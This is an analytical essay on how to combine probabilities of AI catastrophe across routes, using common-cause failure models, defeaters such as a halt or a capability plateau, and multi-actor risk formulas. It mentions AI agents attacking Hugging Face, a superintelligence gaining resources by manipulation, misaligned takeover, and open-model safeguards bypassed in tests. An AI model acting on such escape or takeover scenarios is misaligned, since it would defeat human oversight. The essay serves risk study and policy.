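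A handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear safety regulator, describes several ways to calculate the effect. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which divides a component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

A component can fail alone, or a common cause can disable the whole group at once. Suppose a reactor has three pumps, any one of which can cool it, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three pumps fail one time in a million. If β, the share of each pump's failures that come from a common cause, is 10%, a common cause disables all three one time in a thousand.

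Using different kinds of equipment doesn't always remove a common cause of failure. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Routes to AI catastrophe can similarly look different but depend on the same weakness. Barnett and Scher note that the theft of a powerful model spreads it to more actors and intensifies the AI race, so poor security at one company can contribute to misuse, misalignment and war.

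A common cause makes the reactor less safe, because the reactor loses its cooling only if every pump fails. But it lowers the total probability of AI catastrophe if each route's probability is fixed, because one route is enough to cause a catastrophe. With β at 50%, the four routes in the running example would give a total of about 23%.

The probability of each route depends on safeguards, which can fail together. Dung and Mai give the example of ten alignment techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one working is enough for safety. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

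Correlation can raise the total risk if it affects safeguards as well as routes. Suppose each of the four routes has two safeguards, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If all eight are independent, both safeguards on a given route fail 1% of the time, and the chance of this happening on at least one route is 3.9%. If one shared cause disables all eight in the same 10% of futures, that chance is 10%. A critic who points out that the routes share causes may therefore be giving a reason to raise the estimate, unless the probabilities for the separate routes already allow for safeguards that fail together.

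The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables either everything or nothing, which is too crude for most nuclear plants. According to the NRC, their operators have generally replaced it with models that allow for partial failures, though it remains useful when information is scarce. Engineers can estimate the parameters of these models from records of past failures. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so any value of β for the routes would be a guess.

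### Soares on humanity's competence

Soares thinks his 16 conditions for survival are correlated mainly through humanity's general competence, because people who can solve one of these problems can probably solve the others. So he concedes that the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. But he thinks this competence is low. One of his examples is that the American government responded to Covid by banning private testing and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought.

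Suppose that a competent humanity would certainly meet all 16 conditions, while an incompetent one would have an independent 60% chance of meeting each. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, each condition has a 64% chance of being met overall. Multiplying the 16 chances together, as if the conditions were independent, gives a 0.08% chance of survival. The correct figure is just over 10%, nearly all of which is the chance that humanity is competent. An optimist who put the chance of competence at 60% would get a 60% chance of survival with the same 16 conditions.

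Soares's reply defends his high estimate, since a 90% risk of ruin is consistent with strong correlation. But the estimate then depends mostly on one judgement about humanity's competence. The list matters only because it explains why incompetence would be fatal. In this example, if the list had only eight conditions, an incompetent humanity would still have less than a 2% chance of meeting them all, so adding the other eight hardly changes the result.

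That judgement is hard to make from past events. Windows on Theory contrasts governments' quick response to Covid with their slow response to climate change. Nielsen points out that deaths per airline passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Safety improved partly because airlines and manufacturers lose money immediately when a plane crashes. Nielsen expects many harms from superintelligent AI to stay hidden for a long time and to have no single culprit, and markets provide too little safety under those conditions.

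Humanity seems to be competent at some kinds of problems and not others. I think this weakens Soares's treatment, because a general verdict on humanity can't replace an assessment of each condition. It doesn't by itself make survival more likely, since people could be good at most of the tasks and still fail at a necessary one.

His optimism about misuse also assumes the routes are linked. He expects that if people overcame all the obstacles to safe AGI, those in charge would be reasonable enough to handle the remaining dangers. If he is right, solving alignment would be evidence that misuse is less likely, even if the solution did nothing to prevent misuse.

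### Routes that trade off

Dependence can also be negative, when a change that makes one route less likely makes another more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that people can carry out a long plan with a powerful AI only if it keeps doing what they want. It distinguishes static alignment, where a system's goals match people's goals now, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match as people change their minds. A system with only static alignment may become misaligned later, while a dynamically aligned one is more useful to someone planning to seize power. Similarly, a system that accepts correction lets its developers fix mistakes, but it also lets whoever controls it give it new aims.

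Nielsen adds that alignment work makes AI more useful to customers, which speeds up AI development and the discovery of dangerous technologies. On this view, progress against misalignment strengthens one of the causes the routes share.

Access to AI involves a similar trade-off. Restricting the best systems to a few trusted organisations keeps them away from terrorists but makes it easier for one of those organisations to seize power. Releasing them widely has the opposite effects. Suppose that under tight restrictions, misuse by small groups has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a seizure of power has an 18% chance, and that wide release swaps the two figures. If both policies are equally likely, each danger averages 10%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.82, or 19.6%, compared with 19% for two independent dangers at 10% each.

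Negative dependence therefore raises the total, but only slightly when the probabilities are small and more when they are large. For example, two dangers at 40% each give a total of 64% if they are independent and 80% if they can never occur together.

The trade-off matters more for prevention. In the example, switching from one policy to the other leaves the total at 19.6%, even though it removes most of one danger. Moderate restrictions might do better. If they reduced both dangers to 6%, the total would be under 12%. Windows on Theory also doubts that either extreme would work well, and suggests that the best policy differs by field. In computer security, AI will probably help defenders more than attackers, which favours wide access. In biology the balance is less clear, and restrictions on what models will answer may only provide time to build better defences.

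A response that might reduce one danger can also contribute to another. Windows on Theory outlines a scenario in which terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and reserves all new models for national security and for AI companies' own research. China then begins a secret project of its own, and eventually one side starts a war because it believes it has a temporary advantage.

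Many measures avoid such trade-offs by reducing the risk of takeover or the risk of misuse without increasing the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* calls these "uniform improvements". Its examples include slowing races, having outsiders assess systems before release, making companies liable for harm, and checking who their customers are. The paper concludes that social conditions, unlike many current alignment techniques, may often raise or lower both risks together.

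### Comparing strategies by their risks

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rated four strategies for dealing with advanced AI on four risks. In the first, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In the second, the US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. In the third, governments continue to regulate private companies lightly. In the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

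| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. The ratings don't cover gradual erosion separately. They are judgements by researchers who favour a halt, based mainly on general descriptions of the strategies.

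The table contains both kinds of dependence. Moving from light regulation to a national project lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and lock-in. A global halt has the lowest or joint-lowest rating for every risk, as one would expect if racing drives several of them, but its rating for lock-in is no better than that of light regulation. One possible reason, given in Windows on Theory, is that the intrusive inspections needed to enforce a pause could concentrate power. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, so its low ratings don't mean that the lower risks are likely to be achieved.

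To see how much the dependence matters, suppose that "low", "mid" and "high" mean 2%, 10% and 30%. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from Barnett and Scher.) If the risks are independent within each strategy, the total risk is 15% for a global halt, 44% for threats of sabotage, 60% for light regulation and 66% for a national project. If all four strategies are equally likely, the average is 47%. Averaging each risk across the strategies and then combining the averages as if they were independent gives 48%. Assuming independence barely changes the overall total in this case, because the shared drivers and the trade-offs almost cancel out, but the total depends heavily on which strategy people choose.

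## Developments that would block every route at once

A global halt did well in Barnett and Scher's comparison because it would reduce several dangers at once. A complete and permanent halt might block every route to AI catastrophe. A development with that effect is a common-mode defeater, and its probability limits how high the total risk can be, however many routes anyone lists.

### The ceiling

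Let d be the probability that a common-mode defeater occurs. Futures with a defeater contain no AI catastrophe, so all the catastrophes fall in the remaining share, 1 − d:

total risk = (1 − d) × P(catastrophe if no defeater occurs) ≤ 1 − d.

Suppose d is 30%, and that without a defeater there are ten independent routes, each with a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is then 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰), so the total risk is 0.7 × 0.999, or 69.9%. With a hundred such routes, the total risk is still at most 70%.

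The ceiling matters most to people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. Soares puts the risk from misalignment alone above 90%, which leaves less than a 10% chance that anything blocks every route. The ceiling matters much less in the running example. If the 10% for each route already accounts for a 30% chance of a defeater, each route has a 14.3% chance in the futures without one, and the total is 32% instead of 34%. If the 10% applies only to futures without a defeater, the total falls to 24%.

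Few real developments would block every route completely. If a development has probability d, and catastrophe still has probability r when it occurs, the ceiling on the overall probability of catastrophe rises from 1 − d to 1 − d × (1 − r). With d at 30% and r at 20%, the ceiling rises from 70% to 76%.

### A lasting plateau in capability

AI might stop improving. Cappelen and colleagues define a "technical plateau" as a future in which scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether through terrorists or a rogue system. In their reply to critics, they add that a future in which fairly weak AI caused human extinction over hundreds of years would not count as a plateau. A plateau in this sense would block every route to extinction by AI, but only because the definition excludes any level of AI that could cause it.

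If AI stopped improving at its present level, more routes would stay open. A takeover by a misaligned system would become much less likely, although Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Criminals, businesses and governments could keep finding new uses for existing models. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that models capable of transforming the economy already exist and that people will take a couple of decades to make full use of them. If he is right, people could keep losing influence long after AI stopped improving.

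Recent results in mathematics make it indefensible to claim that AI has plateaued at its early 2026 level. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem posed in 1859, which Alpöge had found using Anthropic's Claude. Volunteers certified the proof within a day, after dozens of people ran its 17 million lines of code through a proof checker (Linford, 2026, *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*). Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Four months before the proof's release, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries.

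The proof is weaker evidence that progress will continue in every field, because computers can check a proof and Narayanan expects AI to improve most at tasks with checkable answers. Much of AI research is harder to check. To test agents on it, Narayanan's team gives them a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have already solved but not published, and those people judge the results.

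Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that frictions will keep AI's contribution to its own development from growing exponentially, so that progress is closer to linear. But linear progress would still eventually reach any given level of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year if trends continue.

AI capabilities could still plateau permanently later, but the later this happens, the more capable AI will already be, and the less of each route the plateau will block.

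### An enforced international halt

Governments could instead agree to ban AI development. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, so countries must have no strong reason to abandon it. It could forbid only systems more powerful than today's, but that line would be fuzzy. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and a ban on programming languages clearer still, but each would deprive people of far more. Enforcement might rely on controlling the special chips used to train large models, which are scarce and very hard to make.

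A ban on AI development has to overcome disagreement about the danger, the commercial and military appeal of AI, and each country's incentive to continue, since a country that continues gets the benefits while everyone shares the risk. If Europe alone banned AI development, the United States and China could carry on and grow faster, which would tempt Europe to drop its ban.

Accidents might persuade governments to ban AI. Cappelen and colleagues note that larger accidents are more likely to bring about a ban but less likely to happen. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but no country has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year. Even where a technology has been successfully halted, the halt has not yet lasted a thousand years.

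A popular argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, by declining to build it, refusing it weapons, keeping control of the resources it needs, or switching it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find most of these chances unpromising once a superintelligence exists, because it could get resources through trade or manipulation. Only the decision not to build it comes early enough, and only that decision would do much about the other routes to catastrophe, since switching off a rogue system doesn't stop a government from misusing an obedient one.

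Even a successful halt would leave some routes partly open. If it allowed existing systems, people could still misuse them or let them take over more of the economy. A halt would end the race to build better AI, but countries might fight over inspections. Cappelen and colleagues describe one version in which leaders ban further development because it threatens an order that favours them. Such a ban could help them hold power permanently.

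In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is law, and an American law would not halt development internationally unless other countries passed similar laws.

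AI companies have moved towards a slowdown instead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up, while predicting that progress "will still seem fast". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf welcomes the concern about racing but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company currently winning. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

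A slowdown in AI progress does not block any route, but it could make a development that blocks every route more likely by giving governments longer to negotiate a halt and institutions longer to adapt.

### A system or coalition that polices the rest

The developer of the first aligned superintelligence, or a group of countries with the best AI, might detect and stop every dangerous project elsewhere. If this worked, it would stop terrorists and other developers' misaligned systems, and it could prevent wars between states too weak to challenge that developer or group.

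But the coalition would itself be an extreme concentration of power. Nobody could stop its leaders from turning it against everyone else, so it would block misuse by small groups while making a permanent seizure of power easier. Suppose such a coalition has a 20% chance of forming and would block every route except its own misuse, which would then have a 25% chance. Total risk could then be as high as 85% (1 − 0.2 × 0.75), compared with 80% if the coalition were harmless. Rivals might also go to war to prevent it from forming.

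Leaving the policing to the AI, with no human in charge, would avoid a human dictatorship, but humanity could permanently lose control of its future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that many people now say they oppose handing the future to AI. Mowshowitz agrees, but warns that ruling out a handover is not itself a plan, and that all the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists.

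Central control also creates a single point of failure, because a flaw in the policing system could remove everyone's protection at once. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares this to the period when many computers ran Microsoft Windows and worms could spread through all of them.

No developer has the necessary lead in late 2026. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's best public model as level with Anthropic's on one index of ability and only three points behind on another. A coalition of governments could do without such a lead, but it would need rivals to cooperate.

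### Institutions that adapt in time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors saw large gains only about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. If AI spreads at that speed, people will have time to notice problems and write rules.

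They apply this view to several risks:

- Races between companies are an old problem, and regulation can end them by making companies pay for unsafe products. In self-driving cars, Waymo has a strong safety culture and leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.
- A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the main defences against misuse have to lie elsewhere, in email filters for instance, or in checks on people who order biological materials.
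- A system that misread its instructions disastrously would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.
- Inequality, surveillance and concentration of power are serious dangers but unlikely to be existential.

This is the most attractive candidate, because it would work against many dangers without stopping AI or putting one group in charge. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out most of the competition route. A US memo also ordered new models into the armed forces within 30 days of release, which suggests that armies may not wait decades to adopt AI.

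Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Safety then depends on how well people have prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund defences for schools, hospitals and power grids, but they call the American record so far "underwhelming" and do not expect a smooth transition.

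Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who admires their account of AI's economic effects but asks what happens if it is wrong. Thompson thinks AI's unforeseen abilities may justify extraordinary government action. They answer that restrictions on AI companies would gain at most a few months, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. This short lag is a good reason to build defences quickly, but also to doubt that institutions will have decades.

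Misalignment is also a problem for their view, because they expect the risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and most were copies of a model OpenAI had not released.

Narayanan limits the claim further in the keynote, saying that the "normal technology" view holds unless there is a future break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Narayanan also says that a world where AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be catastrophic for democracy even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it will take hard political work. Adaptation is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

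### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Even a superintelligence could not predict the weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in measurement grow too quickly. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have a limit like this, and that people are already close to it. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Other limits are practical, such as the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials of a new treatment often take.

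These limits would make it harder for a misaligned system to plan a takeover or persuade people to help. They would do much less to prevent a deadly virus or a war, because killing many people doesn't require the ability to forecast elections. They also wouldn't stop companies from replacing workers with AI that was no better than them but much cheaper. The Riemann proof shows that people were not close to the limit in at least one important field, mathematics.

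Another possible limit is that AI needs people to supply its electricity and build its chips. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument that a superintelligence would therefore keep humanity alive until machines could run the whole economy. This dependence might delay extinction by a misaligned AI that wanted to survive, but it would not deter a human attacker, and an AI could take control of people without killing them.

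### Which routes each development blocks

| Development | Misalignment | Misuse | Competition | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau at present capability | Mostly blocks it | Leaves existing models open to misuse | Removes fear of a rival's breakthrough, but not war | Slows it, but existing AI can still spread |
| Enforced international halt | Blocks it if nobody cheats | Prevents new dangers, but not misuse of existing models | Ends the race, but countries may fight over enforcement | Slows it, but existing AI can still spread |
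| Policing system or coalition | Blocks it if the policing AI is aligned | Stops small groups, but not the people in charge | Blocks it once the coalition dominates | May complete it if people hand over control |
| Institutions that adapt in time | Catches many faults before wide use | Strengthens defences, perhaps too late | Restrains companies more than armies | Could block it |
| Limits on intelligence | Make a takeover harder | Do little | Do little | Slow it |

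None of the five developments blocks all four routes without further assumptions. A halt comes closest, if it is strict enough to cover dangerous systems that already exist and its enforcers don't abuse their powers.

### Improbable, or only partial?

Even if each of these developments is improbable, their chances can add up, just as the risks from several routes can. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance and would block every route, at least one would occur about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), and the total risk could not exceed 77%. A defender of the argument who believes in a 90% risk therefore can't dismiss the developments one at a time as improbable.

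The five developments are not independent, and a shared cause would make it less likely that at least one occurs than if they were. Competent governments, for instance, would improve the prospects of both a halt and timely adaptation. But a halt is probably more likely when a plateau is less likely. Rapid progress makes a plateau less likely, but it was one of Amodei's reasons for proposing a slowdown, and it might eventually persuade governments to stop.

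The better reply is that most defeaters are only partial. If the chance of catastrophe is still 40% when one of the five occurs, the ceiling in the example rises from 77% to 86%. The table supports this reply, whereas the low probabilities are mostly guesses.

Partial defeaters can also work together. Suppose a plateau leaves a 20% risk, nearly all of it from misuse, and institutions then have a 70% chance of building defences that remove the danger. The remaining risk is 6%. Institutions are more likely to succeed during a plateau because they no longer face new kinds of attack every few months. People could also survive without any common-mode defeater by dealing with each route separately, so the true risk may be much lower than the ceiling.

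### Defeaters nobody has thought of

Critics can add that the list of defeaters is probably incomplete. Some have compared Soares's list of obstacles with a list of ways a perpetual motion machine could break down. People are confident that such machines will fail because the laws of physics rule out every design, including those nobody has imagined, not because of a list of possible faults. No similar law rules out every unforeseen way of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

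Defenders can answer that there may be unknown routes too, and that an unknown route needs only one way to cause a catastrophe, while an unknown defeater has to block them all. That makes a complete defeater harder to find. But how much each possibility matters depends on the estimate one starts with:

| Estimate before | After adding a 5% unknown defeater | After adding a 5% unknown route |
|---|---|---|
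| 90% | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% |

Assuming that any overlooked route or blocking development is independent of everything already in the estimate, someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain should worry more about having missed a development that would block every route than about having missed a route. The reverse holds for someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely.

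## Many actors with powerful AI: the chance that one causes catastrophe

Even if nearly everyone with powerful AI uses it peacefully, one person or group could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If n actors each have an independent chance p of causing one in a given year, the rule for combining independent routes gives

chance of catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, the yearly risk is 9.5% for 100 actors and 63% for 1,000. Over y years the exponent becomes n × y, so 100 actors over ten years pose the same total risk as 1,000 actors over one year.

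The formula is one way to estimate the risk from misuse, so adding its result to another estimate of that risk would count it twice. It can also show what an existing estimate implies about each person. Someone who thinks misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next 50 years, and expects 1,000 people to be able to cause one throughout that period, must think that each has about a one in 475,000 chance of doing so in any year.

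### How long a civilization would last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies this formula to the question of why astronomers have found no other civilizations. Sotos, a physician, assumes that a fixed number of actors, n, can end civilization, that each independently has the same probability, p, of trying in any year, and that the first attempt always succeeds. A civilization then survives y years with probability (1 − p)ⁿʸ, and has an even chance of lasting at least about 0.7/(np) years.

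Sotos puts n at about 2 for Earth today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, who control large nuclear arsenals. Biotechnology could raise n enormously. In PubMed, a database of medical research, Sotos found more than 1.5 million names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, with almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If 180,000 people could end civilization and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so per year, civilization would have an even chance of ending within about 39 years. If only 10,000 people could, the risk would still be 1% over ten years.

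These figures rest on assumed values of p and are not forecasts. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer artificial organisms, and none of the authors is known to have a means of ending civilization.

Sotos also counts a civilization as finished once it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, which need not be an existential catastrophe. An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos generalised, counts a civilization as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people remain. Each attack in that model kills half the population on average. A population of ten billion would have to halve 22 times to fall below 4,000, and it could recover between attacks. Civilizations in Cooper's model lasted 8,000 years on average.

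### How many people would use a doomsday device?

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that scholars have studied world-destroying weapons much more than the people who might use them. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres compares a world where virtually everyone has access to many kinds of these weapons with one where a quarter of the population has access to a single kind. The second world would be more dangerous, despite having fewer weapons, if some of its people wanted to use them and nobody in the first world did.

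Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would use such a device, and intuition is a poor guide because very different rates can both sound small. If one person in a million would use it, there are about 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion, and a random group of a million people has a 63% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in a billion, there are eight such people, and the same group has a 0.1% chance of including any.

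In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) also asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened, a question associated with the researcher Luke Kemp. Torres wants researchers to study both questions. This seems right for AI, because if a company released a dangerous model and a stranger misused it, the company would be much easier to identify and regulate in advance than the stranger.

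### Well-meaning people who misjudge

A catastrophe can happen even if nobody wants one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who can each start a project that affects everyone else. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts on their own judgement. Such projects will go ahead more often than they should, because one person who overrates the benefits is enough to start one. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse. The person who values the item most highly wins, and so may well pay too much.

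If 20 laboratories all discover something too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will publish. If publication required three laboratories to agree, the chance would fall to about 8%.

The arithmetic is the same as before, but Sotos's p covers every reason for ending civilization, including hatred, mental illness and accident, while in the unilateralist's curse p is the chance of an honest mistake about a single decision. Background checks that kept out every terrorist would therefore not reduce the chance of such a mistake. Effective Altruism Concepts gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of what can go wrong, and suggests discussing the decision first, deciding as a group or deferring to the others' views. Bostrom and colleagues propose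 a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone.

One objection is that people who act alone are sometimes right, as when an employee exposes a dangerous secret project. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. I find this objection persuasive for reversible actions, but less so for irreversible ones.

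Publishing a powerful model is an irreversible decision. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing its new model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai may have judged the risk correctly, but when several companies have similar models, the public gets one as soon as the least cautious company releases its own, even if the others wait.

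### Actors are not all alike

People with access to a dangerous technology will have different values of p. Sotos notes that these differences make survival less likely if the average p stays the same. If two people each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 75%. If one has a 100% chance and the other has none, the average is still 50% but catastrophe is certain. The effect is usually slight when the probabilities are small.

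Who gets access matters more. Suppose 10,000 people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and one person in 10,000 in the general population would use them. If access is random, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 would cause a catastrophe is 63%. If years of training and security checks make dangerous people a tenth as likely to get access, the chance falls to about 10%. If dangerous people seek out the technology and are ten times as likely to get it, catastrophe is almost certain. Sotos mentions someone who learns the necessary skills specifically to end civilization. AI could make those skills much easier to learn.

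An actor with access to AI may still lack access to a weapon. Sotos counts only actors who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. Designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, yet Sotos still gives n as 2. Machines could also count as actors, although a thousand copies of one misaligned system would not be independent, because they would share its faults.

### Uncertainty that all actors share

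Nobody knows whether a cheap means of destroying humanity exists, and the answer is the same for everyone. If there is an even chance that none exists, and p is otherwise 0.2%, its average is still 0.1%. But with 1,000 actors the risk in the first year is

0.5 × (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.43,

or 43%, compared with 63% if p is known to be 0.1%. Over ten years the difference is larger, because the risk can never exceed 50%, while the simple formula makes catastrophe almost certain. So for a given average, differences between actors raise the risk, but uncertainty that applies to all of them lowers it.

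If 1,000 people had access for a year without a catastrophe, the chance that there was a means of destruction that requires few resources would fall from 50% to about 12%. This would be little comfort if AI were improving quickly, because a more capable model might find a method that earlier models had missed.

### Defenders and early disasters

Most people who get powerful AI will not attack anyone, and many will use it for defence. Suppose 100 actors each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the total yearly risk about 9.5%. If the number of actors rises to 1,000 but better defences cut each one's chance to 0.01%, the total stays about the same.

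Sotos doubts that defence against engineered diseases would keep up. People would have to detect an attack, develop a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease took hold. A defence against one attack might not work against the next. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilization could remain vulnerable for a million years. But that figure holds only if people counter the attacks one at a time. Air filters work against many germs at once, and AI might let researchers prepare many defences in parallel.

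As Sotos says, the model also leaves out near misses. This omission may matter most, because an attack is more likely to fail or do limited damage than to destroy civilization. Suppose a visible but lesser disaster is nine times as likely as a catastrophe, and governments respond to the first such disaster by preventing all further attempts. The first event then has a 10% chance of being a catastrophe. Having more actors makes that event happen sooner, but the total risk cannot exceed 10%, whether there are 100 actors or 100,000.

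That result holds only if restrictions work. Governments can stop a company from offering a model, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### How fast powerful AI spreads

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model, but that publishing the weights permanently gives up these options and lets users remove the safeguards that remain.

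Evaluators usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that was equally capable and comparing dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more.

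| Published | Evaluator | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. Raschka found that several major open models since 2024 were about two to six months behind when they came out. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, which suggests the gap has narrowed, but there is no clear trend across the different measures.

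The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Raschka also compares only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

Because open models lag the best closed models by months, restricting the closed ones delays the spread of an ability but doesn't prevent it, as long as other developers keep publishing their models. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open model had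 similarly strong abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. But CAISI had also warned that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

The lag matters for catastrophe only once some model can provide what an attacker lacks. Even then, the attacker may need materials, equipment and skill that no model supplies, so the lag alone does not determine n. If knowledge is the only obstacle, n could rise from a few companies to many thousands of people within a year or two. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If materials are the main obstacle, n might hardly change. AISI also warns against generalizing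 from its hacking tests to other abilities, so the lag in biology might be longer or shorter than the 4 to 7 months in hacking.

### Limiting access or sharing it

Some people conclude from the formula that access must be limited. If a single success would be irreversible, each additional actor adds risk, and publishing a model permanently adds an unknown number of actors. Sotos wonders whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce p to zero, but keeping n small requires control over a few developers rather than watching everybody, though those developers are in several countries and some of them are rivals.

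Others conclude that wide access is the better protection, because defenders greatly outnumber attackers and need good tools. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive AI, not just through a few companies with closed models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital takes longer.

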